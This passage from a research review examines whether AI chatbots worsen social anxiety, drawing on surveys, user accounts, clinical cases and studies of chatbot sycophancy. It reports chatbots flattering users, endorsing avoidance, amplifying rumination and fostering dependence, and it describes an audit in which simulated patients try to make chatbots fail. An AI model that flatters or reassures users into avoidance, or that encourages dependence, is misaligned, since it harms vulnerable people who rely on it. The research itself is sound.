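Most of the research teams acknowledge that a one-time survey can't show whether social anxiety or dependence on chatbots came first, but titles with phrases like "leads to" and "influences" make this easy to forget.

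### The same students asked three times

Jiangnan Hu's three-wave study improves on the one-time surveys by following the same people. Hu surveyed students at four vocational colleges in the Chinese provinces of Jiangxi and Guangdong at the beginning, middle and end of the spring 2026 semester, about eight weeks apart. All had recently used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Doubao or DeepSeek, and their use averaged 39 minutes a day. Of the 1,500 students who gave valid answers in the first wave, 1,200 completed all three.

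Hu measured how supported students felt by chatbots, not how dependent they were on them. The scale, adapted from one about support from people online, covers emotional support, companionship, information and practical help. A student who finds a chatbot useful for homework could therefore score fairly high without feeling close to it.

The analysis used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each later score from earlier ones. For social anxiety, it has roughly this form:

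later anxiety = *a*(earlier anxiety) + *b*(earlier chatbot support) + effects of other earlier scores

The coefficient *b* indicates whether students who felt more supported by chatbots had more social anxiety later than students who started out equally anxious but felt less supported. The "other scores" include loneliness, depression and support from people. The table gives the main coefficients, in standard deviations.

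| Earlier score | Later score | First to second wave | Second to third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot support | Social interaction anxiety | +0.161 | +0.158 |
| Chatbot support | Loneliness | −0.043 (not significant) | −0.166 |
| Social interaction anxiety | Loneliness | +0.198 | +0.232 |

In both intervals, students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious about dealing with people. They were also less lonely at the end of the semester, but not clearly so in the middle. The links are small. A student one standard deviation above average in chatbot support would later score about two points higher on the 80-point Social Interaction Anxiety Scale than an otherwise similar student with average support, and about one point lower on a loneliness scale that runs from 8 to 32.

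The average score on the anxiety scale fell from 41.1 to 34.0 between the first two waves, while average chatbot support barely changed. Many of the students who felt well supported by chatbots therefore probably became less anxious over the semester, but by less than their classmates, which would still leave them more anxious than expected.

The scores are surprisingly high for a sample that Hu had not selected for anxiety. The usual cut-off on this scale is 34, and the average student started well above it and finished close to it. Either these colleges have many anxious students, or the cut-off is poorly suited to their students.

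### Who felt less lonely

Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness at the end of the semester only among students who had good support from people at the start. The coefficient was −0.287 for students one standard deviation above average in human support and −0.023, practically zero, for those one standard deviation below. This fits the enhancement hypothesis better than the compensation hypothesis, because the students who most needed company gained no detectable relief.

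Human support also weakened the link between chatbot support and later social anxiety. Calculated from the published coefficients, the link was roughly 0.24 for students with little human support and 0.08 for those with a lot. Isolated students, the kind of people companion chatbots are often meant to help, had the strongest link with later anxiety and no matching benefit for loneliness.

Hu suggests that well-supported students may use a chatbot to sort out their feelings or plan how to ask someone for help, and then ask. A student with nobody to ask can't take the second step. This explanation is plausible, but Hu did not record what students used chatbots for in enough detail to test it. People who feel well supported by friends may also view every kind of support more positively, including a chatbot's, and tend to become less lonely whether or not they use one.

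### What a cross-lagged model leaves open

Adjusting for earlier anxiety doesn't fully account for lasting differences between people. Suppose a student is usually quite anxious and usually feels that her chatbot cares about her. In March she fills in the questionnaire after a good week and gets an unusually low anxiety score. By May she is back to her usual level. Because the model's only measure of her earlier anxiety is the March score, this change counts as an increase, and it may look like an effect of the chatbot support she reported in March. If enough students are like her, *b* will be positive even if chatbots have no effect.

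A newer version of the model deals with this by estimating each person's usual level and examining departures from it. It can show whether a student is more anxious than usual after a period of feeling more supported than usual, which is much closer to what we want to know. Hu tried to fit this version, but the calculation did not settle on a stable answer. The version Hu used instead did not fit the data adequately at first, and Hu improved the fit by adding links after seeing the results.

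The model also allows for earlier anxiety to influence later chatbot support, but the main article doesn't report a coefficient for this effect. The coefficient would help show whether anxious students turn to chatbots, which Hu accepts they may do.

Another problem concerns how Hu found the students. Instructors sent the questionnaire to whole classes through WeChat, and the data don't record who was in which class. Classmates share teachers, friends and gossip, so their answers tend to be alike, and 1,200 students in classes provide less information than 1,200 unrelated students. If classes had 40 students each and 5% of the variation in scores lay between classes, the sample would be worth only about 400 unrelated people for estimating an average:

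1,200 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.05) ≈ 407

Margins of error would then be about 1.7 times as wide, though they usually widen less for links between two scores. The links between chatbot support and later anxiety look strong enough to hold up after such a correction, but a borderline result, such as the slight drop in mid-semester loneliness among students with good human support (*p* = 0.046), might not.

Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The average depression score was almost the same in the second and third waves (12.4 and 12.5), with a similar spread, but the share of students above the cut-off for moderate depression reportedly rose from 55% to 73%. This may be a clerical error, but it matters because the main model adjusts for depression.

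### Distress before dependence

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Distressed adolescents became more dependent partly because they used AI to escape their troubles or to feel connected. The description matches *AI technology panic* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), which used a cross-lagged model to test whether AI dependence is bad for mental health.

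The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Huang and colleagues measured dependence and general distress, while Hu measured how supported students felt and their social anxiety. Chatbots could make students slightly more nervous around people without making them more depressed. Finding no effect of dependence also doesn't rule out a small one, which is easy to miss. In both studies, lasting differences between people can be mistaken for effects.

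Nagata and colleagues judge that research so far shows distress preceding dependence more consistently than dependence preceding worsening distress. This seems a fair reading, but the evidence is thin and mostly concerns depression and general anxiety. For social anxiety, the three-wave study is a reason to keep open the possibility that dependence comes first.

### Why people use AI and how much

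Suh and colleagues used a longer interval. In August 2025 they surveyed 114 American adults about problematic AI use. These adults had taken part in an experiment on AI use a year earlier, and at the end of it had rated four kinds of motive for using AI: getting things done, entertainment, companionship and escape. The motives scale came from the study of Chinese adolescents.

People with stronger motives of any kind reported more problematic use a year later (a correlation of 0.55 for all four motives combined). Using AI for emotional purposes, such as managing one's feelings, accounted for about 60% of this link, and frequency of use for about 18%. Emotional use mattered even for people who had mainly wanted to get things done. This suggests that how often the student opens her chatbot matters less than whether she uses it to prepare her point or to ease her dread of the seminar.

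The comparison between purpose and frequency is less secure than the prediction from motives. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same questionnaire, and one item on problematic use asks about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is an emotional purpose. They still found a link between the two when they repeated the analysis without that item. But they can't tell whether emotional use or problematic use came first, and a person who has lost control of her chatbot use may well start using chatbots for comfort.

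Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), but people who reported problematic use were somewhat lonelier at the time (a correlation of 0.29). This fits poorly with the idea that loneliness comes before problematic use. But the sample was only 114 people, so the true correlation with earlier loneliness could be as high as about 0.2.

The original experiment also provides a small test of whether emotional use causes problems. The researchers assigned some participants to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, and the others to carry on as normal. A year later, average problematic use was 1.68 out of 5 in the first group and 1.52 in the second, but the difference was not significant. The first group was also lonelier, but this difference was no longer significant after correction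 for multiple comparisons. Five weeks of assigned conversations is a small amount of use, so these results mainly rule out large lasting effects.

Suh and colleagues did not measure social anxiety, and only 7 of their 114 participants scored above the midpoint for problematic use. People who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the study may have lost some of those most at risk.

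### Whether to call it addiction or attachment

Critics doubt that any of this research has established addiction. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 papers, 22 of which reported first-hand findings about how people use conversational AI. Yan rated 16 of the 22 as weak evidence about cause and effect, 6 as moderate and none as strong. Yan also objects that researchers use one word for several things. Some dependence scales measure loss of control, some measure handing over tasks and some measure emotional closeness, and a high score on one is a poor guide to scores on the others.

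Yan argues that researchers should speak of dependence only when people have lost control of their use or it is harming them. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues make a similar argument in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), which Suh and colleagues cite. Survey scores support this caution. Students in the survey by Li, Shi and colleagues averaged 18.2, just above the midpoint of a problematic-use scale that runs from 6 to 30. If such a score meant addiction, about half of the students would be addicted. It seems more likely that many of them were reporting heavy use.

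Yan's review has weaknesses too. Yan chose and rated the papers alone and did not keep full records of the searches, so another reviewer might have selected different papers. Some users do describe something close to addiction. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on people who said that a chatbot dominated their thoughts, that they had tried and failed to quit, and that they were distressed without it. The most common type was escapist roleplay, in which people become immersed in a fictional world they created with the chatbot. These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is or whether social anxiety makes it more likely.

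Yan does not treat closeness to a chatbot as proof of dependence, because a person can feel close to one and still stop using it whenever she likes. Researchers also disagree about how deep this closeness is. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, describes a study suggesting that these bonds rest more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. By contrast, according to HBS AI Institute's *Future Proof with AI*, Julian De Freitas argues that people's relationships with AI companions draw on the same psychological systems they use to give care to one another and receive it.

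The disagreement over habit and attachment matters in practice for someone with social anxiety. A new evening routine might be enough to loosen a bond that is mostly habit, but if she is attached to the chatbot, losing it could feel like losing a friend when she has few others. Questionnaires about closeness are a poor way to tell the two apart, because people can report warm feelings in either case. Their reactions when a chatbot changes or disappears would be more revealing. Yan cites a qualitative study in which Replika users described distress linked to the app's instability.

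## Accounts from users and clinicians

Researchers have interviewed chatbot users and read their posts and chats, and clinicians have described patients. These accounts include details that a dependence score leaves out, such as what people type to a chatbot and why they open it instead of phoning a friend. They show how reliance develops in particular people, but not how common it is, because people who volunteer for interviews or post on chatbot forums are not typical users. They also can't establish that a chatbot caused what followed, since nobody knows how the same person would have fared without it. None of the six studies of users below measured social anxiety, although many of the people in them describe a fear of being judged.

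### Asking a chatbot first

*Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 students, most of them studying for a master's or a PhD, and interviewed 14. One interviewee was afraid of annoying people by repeatedly failing to understand them, and thought AI would be more patient. Another liked finding out how things are done without asking anyone or having to "be a creep" and watch. She also found it easier to use a tool that didn't know her family or friends and wouldn't tell anybody.

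Her last reason concerns consequences rather than the chatbot's lack of feelings, and her relief was fragile because she worried that immigration officers or her family in India might get hold of what she had typed. Other interviewees felt criticised by the AI itself. One found DeepSeek's replies condescending. Another asked for feedback on a conversation with her advisor, and the criticism made her overthink it, much like the "post-mortem" in Clark and Wells's cycle.

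Of the 56 students who had used AI to help them adapt, 46 had asked about practical matters such as etiquette, writing or their accent, and only 11 had used it for stress, loneliness or homesickness. Overall, the students preferred advice from people. Asking a chatbot first isn't necessarily avoidance, because it can lead to a conversation with a person. One interviewee, for example, asked how to approach a professor. But a student who uses the chatbot to avoid talking to the professor gets no practice at having that conversation.

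People who use AI to plan difficult conversations give similar reasons. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. One man said asking people for help embarrassed him and made him feel he owed them a favour. Participants typically first asked what had gone wrong and what the other person might be thinking, then asked for a strategy or rehearsed. They preferred to find their own words with friends, partners and family because the AI's wording sounded artificial.

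Some users wanted to be judged, and asked AI whether they were in the wrong because their friends always took their side. This suggests that people don't turn to chatbots only to avoid being evaluated. Perhaps they find criticism easier to take from a chatbot because they don't risk losing a friend.

A teacher in Wan and Hwang's study, given the pseudonym Coco, gave one of the clearer accounts of transfer from AI to human conversation. She had lost all her money to a scam, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. The AI suggested that they were probably worried. When she later explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she has since told them more about her life. But Coco also wondered whether the good communicator she became with AI was really her, and whether people would accept her without it, which sounds like a misattribution of safety.

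About half of the participants thought AI had made little or no difference to their relationships, yet most of them wanted to keep using it. Those who had found it helpful tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned what they needed, and others were wary of relying on it too much. Falling use can therefore be a sign that the AI helped, although people whose relationships improved for other reasons would also have had less to ask about.

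### Telling it what people have judged

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 adults recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions. The participants had used chatbots for four months to five years. One autistic participant said that people judged them for oversharing and that they felt safer sharing certain things with AI. This participant had also used a separate "therapeutic" chat every day for six months to analyse their social interactions, then deleted it after realising they could do this alone.

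Autism is a different condition from social anxiety, though a person can have both. Therapists treating social anxiety usually assume that the feared rejection is unlikely, but this participant described judgement that had already happened. Explaining why a conversation went badly might give them information they lacked. The student in the seminar probably knows the social rules well enough and doubts only her performance, so the same daily analysis might just prolong her post-mortem.

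Other participants used companions for reasons that had little to do with fear. One dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper conversation. Another took recurring worries to a chatbot at two in the morning because they seemed too repetitive to share with friends. A few used AI to prepare for interacting with people. One had built a game for practising social situations, whose characters represented different ways of relating to those close to them. Another said that opening up to AI had made them want more social contact and feel more confident, but couldn't tell whether this came from the chatbot's constant praise or from working through personal problems.

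Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found similar attractions in Reddit discussions. People valued being able to talk without burdening anyone, and they used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations. Both studies relied on users' own descriptions, and Eom and Renner say their study can't establish whether companions improve well-being or displace relationships.

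### From disclosure to reliance

Chat logs don't depend on what users remember. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They removed transcripts that were only role-play, leaving 114 transcripts. Three to five people read each one and marked every user message that showed one of 14 behaviours connected with overreliance. The table lists seven of these behaviours.

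| What the user did | Transcripts (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Treated the chatbot as a real companion | 58 |
| Told it about their private life | 35 |
| Trusted its personal advice | 22 |
| Sought comfort or emotional support from it | 16 |
| Let it judge their feelings or decisions | 13 |
| Said they had no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Kept coming back compulsively | 1 |

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the transcripts. The list includes harmless acts, so this figure is not a rate of dependence. One user was counted for asking a chatbot for stories about its "life as a spy". Only 14% of transcripts showed the user seeking comfort from the chatbot, and five of those transcripts contained 61% of all the marked messages.

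The table counts different people at one time, so it doesn't show whether anyone moved from companionship to compulsion. The numbers do fall in that order, as they would if many people took the first steps and few went further. But most of the chats were too short to show a habit forming. Of the histories Nguyen and colleagues had dates for, half covered about two and a half hours or less.

The longer conversations show the steps more clearly. One woman told a chatbot called Lexa about conflicts with her mother and stepfather and about infidelity in her relationship. She said that talking to it brought relief, and she returned with more problems. She later told it that she would always love it for helping her through some of her hardest times, and asked whether repeating the same mistakes made her a bad person. A man asked a chatbot called Psychologist why a girl he liked had changed towards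 him, and later whether he should still try to see her. Both had found comfort in confiding in a chatbot, returned to it because of that comfort, and begun to ask it for decisions or verdicts they might have reached alone or with a friend.

Even so, Lexa encouraged the woman to seek support from people, and she reported that venting to others had helped her. When it suggested a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one. A chatbot may give someone in her position support that she was already lacking.

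Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm in 12 transcripts, often alongside reliance. Some of this overlap comes from their definitions, because they counted emotional dependence as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. They do not claim that one caused the other.

### What becomes secondary

Teenagers' posts about chatbots sometimes show what they gave up to spend time chatting, which chat logs rarely do. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. They used an AI classifier to pick out posts probably written by people aged 13 to 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the classifier's teenage labels were correct, but no one verified the writers' ages. The researchers had also searched for terms connected with attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts can't show how common these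 problems are among teenagers. They paraphrased the quotations to protect the writers.

One user could say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge them. Another practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt, which is how rehearsal is supposed to carry over to real life.

Other users described what their chatbot use had displaced. One used a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Namvarpour and colleagues note that this user defined dependence by what had become secondary, not just by how often they chatted. The loss isn't always visible to others. Another user did well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it, because they had spent lessons thinking about the chatbot.

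One account suggests that people could withdraw from others without becoming more afraid of them. The writer said that a chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. A social anxiety questionnaire might miss this change, because the person would find company less appealing but no more frightening. Someone who was already afraid would have one less reason to face the fear.

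Reactions to losing access also suggest that some of these bonds are more than habit. One user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and another built a replacement because they couldn't bear to wait. After an update changed a character's personality, one user described the character as dead. These are extreme cases from posts that the researchers selected partly for distress, and many other users presumably weren't upset.

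### Ashamed of the chatbot

People who rely on a non-judgmental chatbot can fear being judged for it or feel bad about needing it. In the teenagers' posts, one writer feared that others would see users of companion chatbots as morally inferior, and another felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be. A woman in the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied told her chatbot that venting to an AI made her sad because it felt as though she had nobody else.

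The fear of other people's opinion has some basis. All of Wan and Hwang's participants had asked AI for advice about relationships, yet a few thought it insincere when others did the same, and one called it a shortcut. Most participants saw it as a sign of effort. Nourian and colleagues also report self-judgement about using AI for emotional matters, but the student they quote sounds more distrustful of the designer than ashamed. The student was "creeped out" that anyone would design an AI to manipulate their emotions and become a friend.

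For someone with social anxiety, this kind of shame could increase reliance on the chatbot. If the student is embarrassed about her evenings with it, she has one more thing to hide from her classmates, and the chatbot may be the only listener she can tell. This loop is plausible, but none of these studies tracked whether it happens. Researchers could test it by asking users about shame and chatbot use every few weeks.

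Some users also came to fear disappointing the chatbot. A teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the teenager knew it wasn't real. A woman who treated her chatbot as a romantic partner apologised for not making enough time for it and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back. This fits mind perception theory, because a user who starts to treat the chatbot as a partner with feelings may worry about letting it down too. Design can encourage this, for example when a character acts upset that the user is going away.

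The psychiatrist John Torous says in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use* that patients often don't mention their chatbot use, so clinicians need to ask. His team sent more than 100 clinicians a scenario about a man with OCD and anxiety who had left a helpful support group and now spent several hours a night with a chatbot. Most responded with curiosity, but many didn't think to ask about the amount and pattern of use. Torous recommends also asking what the patient talks about, how they feel afterwards and whether the chatbot has replaced anything. The last question is especially relevant to social anxiety, because a clinicians' group he describes worried that chatbots could deepen withdrawal in people who struggle socially. The scenario was hypothetical, so it is not evidence that this has happened.

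### What clinicians have seen

The most direct clinical observation about social anxiety comes from Melissa Harrison, an exposure therapist, in the Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT*. She has seen clients with several conditions, including social anxiety, OCD and generalised anxiety disorder, use AI for reassurance. They ask it to analyse social interactions, predict outcomes or confirm that their thoughts are normal. They go through much the same loop that Aboujaoude describes, and some reword the question to get a better answer. Harrison noticed a similar habit in herself when she kept asking ChatGPT about her new baby.

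The therapist gives no numbers and doesn't describe any client with social anxiety in detail. In her job, she also mostly meets people whose anxiety is already a problem. Her account is good evidence that the pattern occurs. She does not regard all AI use as part of it, and distinguishes asking that helps clients do more from asking that only quiets their doubt while they trust their own judgement less.

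For a client who compulsively checks social cues and wants AI to predict a conversation, Harrison suggests either not asking, or asking once and then deliberately not rehearsing or changing anything because of the answer. This is stricter than the advice of the psychology instructor whose students rehearsed class discussions with a chatbot, but the two may have different people in mind. Rehearsal could help a student who otherwise says nothing, while someone who already checks every sentence needs practice at speaking without rehearsing.

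The two detailed clinical cases involve conditions other than social anxiety disorder. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. She used ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social interactions and make decisions, and became less comfortable doing these things without it. She had previously functioned well socially and at work, and her doctors found no personality disorder or marked perfectionism. Her case suggests that reliance can develop in people without lifelong social difficulties, but it can't show how someone with social anxiety disorder would respond.

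Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, present a teaching case about Ms A, a 27-year-old paralegal who also had generalised anxiety disorder. Colleagues were undermining her, and she lay awake going over it. She didn't want a higher dose of her antidepressant and couldn't find a suitable therapist, so she began talking to a chatbot a friend had recommended. Soon she was using it throughout the day to write emails and handle her team.

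| | Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stress at work | 6 | 5 |
| When she was starting to use the chatbot | 16 | 14 |
| Six months later | 8 | 6 |
| Nine months later | 18 | 14 |

At six months Ms A felt more relaxed, and she credited the chatbot with helping her reframe negative thoughts. In a six-month study, she would have counted as a success. By nine months she had noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her language and sometimes amplified her rumination. She also felt more isolated from the peers she used to turn to for support. When she got angry with it, it replied that its goal was to be useful, not to be liked, which upset her more. A chatbot is easy to confide in because it doesn't need to be liked, but by then she seems to have wanted a listener that cared about her.

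Her work had also become more stressful, which could explain the relapse even if the chatbot played no part. The earlier improvement is just as hard to attribute to the chatbot, since she had started using it at a bad time and might have recovered anyway. After the nine-month visit, she agreed to a higher dose of her antidepressant and began searching seriously for a therapist trained in CBT.

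## Tests of whether chatbots challenge anxious users or only agree

Ms A's chatbot rarely criticised her, but it also mostly repeated her own views back to her. "Non-judgmental" can mean not condemning a person or not questioning the person's beliefs and plans. Therapists try to question a client's beliefs and plans without condemning the client.

If someone tells a chatbot that she wants to skip a party because "everyone will see I'm awkward", the chatbot could reply in at least three ways.

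| Reply | Condemns her? | Questions her belief or plan? |
|---|---|---|
| "That's childish. Everyone else manages to go to parties." | Yes | Yes |
| "That sounds exhausting. You don't owe anyone your evening, so stay in and rest." | No | No |
| "Lots of people dread parties, and it's your decision. What do you think people would do if they noticed? Could you go for half an hour and find out?" | No | Yes |

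The second reply is kind and would be right if she had flu. But if she is staying home out of fear, it supports her avoidance. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users it should correct or challenge.

Disagreeing with her isn't enough either. A chatbot that promised her nobody would notice would contradict her belief but also reassure her, and by Craske and colleagues' reasoning she would then learn less from the party. The third reply asks her what she predicts and leaves her to test it at the party.

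Training may push chatbots towards the second reply. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) points out that companies train them partly on which answers people prefer, which can encourage agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too agreeable.

### What an agreeable chatbot does to talking with people

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 American adults. The researchers gave GPT-4o different instructions to create three versions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral version gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone, so the challenging version was supposed to question people's reasoning without being colder to them.

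| Study | People | What they did | Main results (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated how much each kind of support would matter from someone close or from an AI | Wanted more emotional support (0.77) and esteem support (0.64) from people |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic or neutral version | Got more emotional support (0.54) and esteem support (0.73) from the sycophantic one |
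| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then predicted how a talk with a friend, partner or relative would go | After the sycophantic version, expected more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt they had talked enough (0.26) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of the three versions, or had no chatbot | With the sycophantic version, less satisfied with their social contact than with the neutral one (0.20) |
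| 5 | 500 | Tried all three versions, unlabelled, and chose one to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic version |

Mind perception theory gave a reason to doubt that a chatbot could supply esteem support. Study 2 weakens that doubt, because people reported feeling more validated by the chatbot than by a version that withheld validation. This does not show that the feeling is as valuable as a friend's approval, and the later studies suggest that it does not extend beyond the chat. After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version felt no better understood by other people than those who used the neutral one.

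The effort result in Study 3 is small and only narrowly significant (p = 0.03), and participants never had the conversation they were making predictions about. It still matters for social anxiety, because the student from the seminar already expects classmates to misunderstand her. If an evening with a chatbot that agrees with her makes her expect talking to them to take slightly more effort, she has another reason to put it off. Feeling that she has talked enough might stop her from phoning a friend, but it might also cut short her post-mortem.

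In Study 4, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. In a random pair with one person from each group, the sycophantic chatbot's user would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did (d = −0.03). The gap between their inclination to ask the AI for personal advice and their inclination to ask friends and family also narrowed by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale.

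Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because they had started comparing the humans in their lives with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by those humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This is another mediation analysis, though, and someone who had a disappointing week with friends might rate both her social life and her friends' understanding lower.

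Two design features probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do harm there. They also ran the neutral replies through a second step that removed leftover affirmation, so the neutral version was less agreeable than GPT-4o normally is. The satisfaction result compares two chatbots, so balanced conversations may have raised satisfaction while agreement had no effect.

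The effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report testing whether social anxiety made a difference, so it is unclear whether anxious people would be affected more. They might be, because they have more to gain from an easy listener. But those who already find company unsatisfying might be affected less, because their satisfaction has less room to fall.

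In Study 5, people who chose the sycophantic version mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often called its advice objective. Each trial conversation lasted only three turns, which favours a version that feels good immediately, but people also form first impressions of real chatbots quickly.

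### How often a chatbot agrees without being told to

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. An automatic classifier checked about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what they should do. It found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. For instance, Claude agreed outright that someone else was in the wrong after hearing one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

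Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user objected to something Claude had written, and in 9% of the others. So if the woman with the party got the third reply and answered that Claude didn't understand and people really would stare, she might be more likely to get the second reply next. Anthropic used its own models to grade its own product, and the classifier looked for flattery and unwarranted agreement in general, so Claude could gently reassure someone out of going to a party without being rated very sycophantic.

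### An audit with simulated patients

SIM-VAIL is an automated audit for that subtler problem. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play people with mental health problems and talk to nine chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. *Nature Medicine* published the audit on 7 August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

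The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want. These were agreement with a harmful belief, reassurance that allows avoidance, a close and dependent bond, permission for something risky, help in playing down symptoms, and admiration for extreme states. That makes 30 profiles. Each profile talked to each chatbot three times:

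5 × 6 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations

Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. The model that played the users also scored each turn from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including overall "concerning behavior", sycophancy, reinforcing harmful beliefs, feeding avoidance or reassurance loops, encouraging dependence, and stigma. A second model scored each conversation as a whole.

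The whole-conversation score is important for reassurance because a judge needs the full conversation to detect that a user keeps asking for reassurance and the chatbot keeps giving it. In the turn-by-turn scoring, the judge is given only the latest exchange, so a kind answer looks the same whether the user has asked once or five times.

None of the profiles was of a user with social anxiety. The nearest was a user with insecure attachment and avoidance, who fears rejection and wants to hear that it is safer to keep her distance and not raise hard topics. Only 27 of the 810 conversations used this profile. She fears losing partners and therapists, while someone with social anxiety may be just as afraid of strangers at a party. A depressed profile behaves much like someone with social anxiety, cancelling plans and avoiding people, but the reason given is exhaustion.

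Concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated psychosis and mania, intermediate with depression and insecure attachment, and least severe with OCD. Among the things users wanted, reassurance produced the lowest scores. This is mildly good news for anxious users, but the scale may partly explain it. A high score means clearly harmful behaviour, and helping someone miss one party is hardly dangerous, although missing many would be harmful.

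The kind of problem also differed by user. One pattern the researchers found across the 13 scores separated conversations with dependence, avoidance and reassurance from those with stigma or harm to others. Conversations with the depressed, obsessive and insecurely attached users were closer to the first group. These users were the most like socially anxious people, and with them the chatbots more often failed by being agreeable than by condemning.

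The chatbots' scores for concerning behaviour varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, barely above the minimum, GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users and scored the individual turns, so the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's average rose to 1.9, which is still low. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is now less useful than the method.

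Scores rose as conversations went on, though more gradually for simulated users with insecure attachment than for those with mania or psychosis. Some of this rise came from the test's design, because the researchers told the simulated users to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail. When they replaced one such message with a calmer one, the chatbot's next reply was much less concerning. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", but this seems too strong, because most real users aren't trying to make a chatbot fail. Real conversations could also be worse, since people return for months to chatbots that keep information from earlier conversations.

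To check the AI judge's scoring, 27 doctors rated a sample of exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at only 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but doctors don't agree very well on what counts as concerning. Only ten of the 27 named a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did.

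The doctors mostly found the simulated users' messages believable. The audit can show that a chatbot endorsed staying home from a party. But because the users were simulated, it can't show whether that reply would make a real person more likely to stay home, or whether a better one would reduce their fear or get them to go.

### How clinicians rate AI therapy

A chatbot instructed to deliver CBT should challenge people more, since that is part of the treatment. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked 54 clinicians, mostly Danish and Swedish, to rate replies to five invented patient messages from an online CBT course. Each message had one reply by a therapist and one by Llama 3.1, an AI model the researchers ran on their own computers. The clinicians didn't know which was which. The invented patients had functional somatic disorder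 (lasting physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better), not social anxiety.

The AI and the therapists scored almost the same for overall quality, at 4.00 and 3.96 out of 5. The AI scored higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93). In written comments, however, clinicians described some AI replies as generic, too empathetic and not challenging enough, and saw a risk that these replies would reinforce avoidance. They praised the therapists' replies for balancing empathy with challenge and suggesting concrete changes in behaviour.

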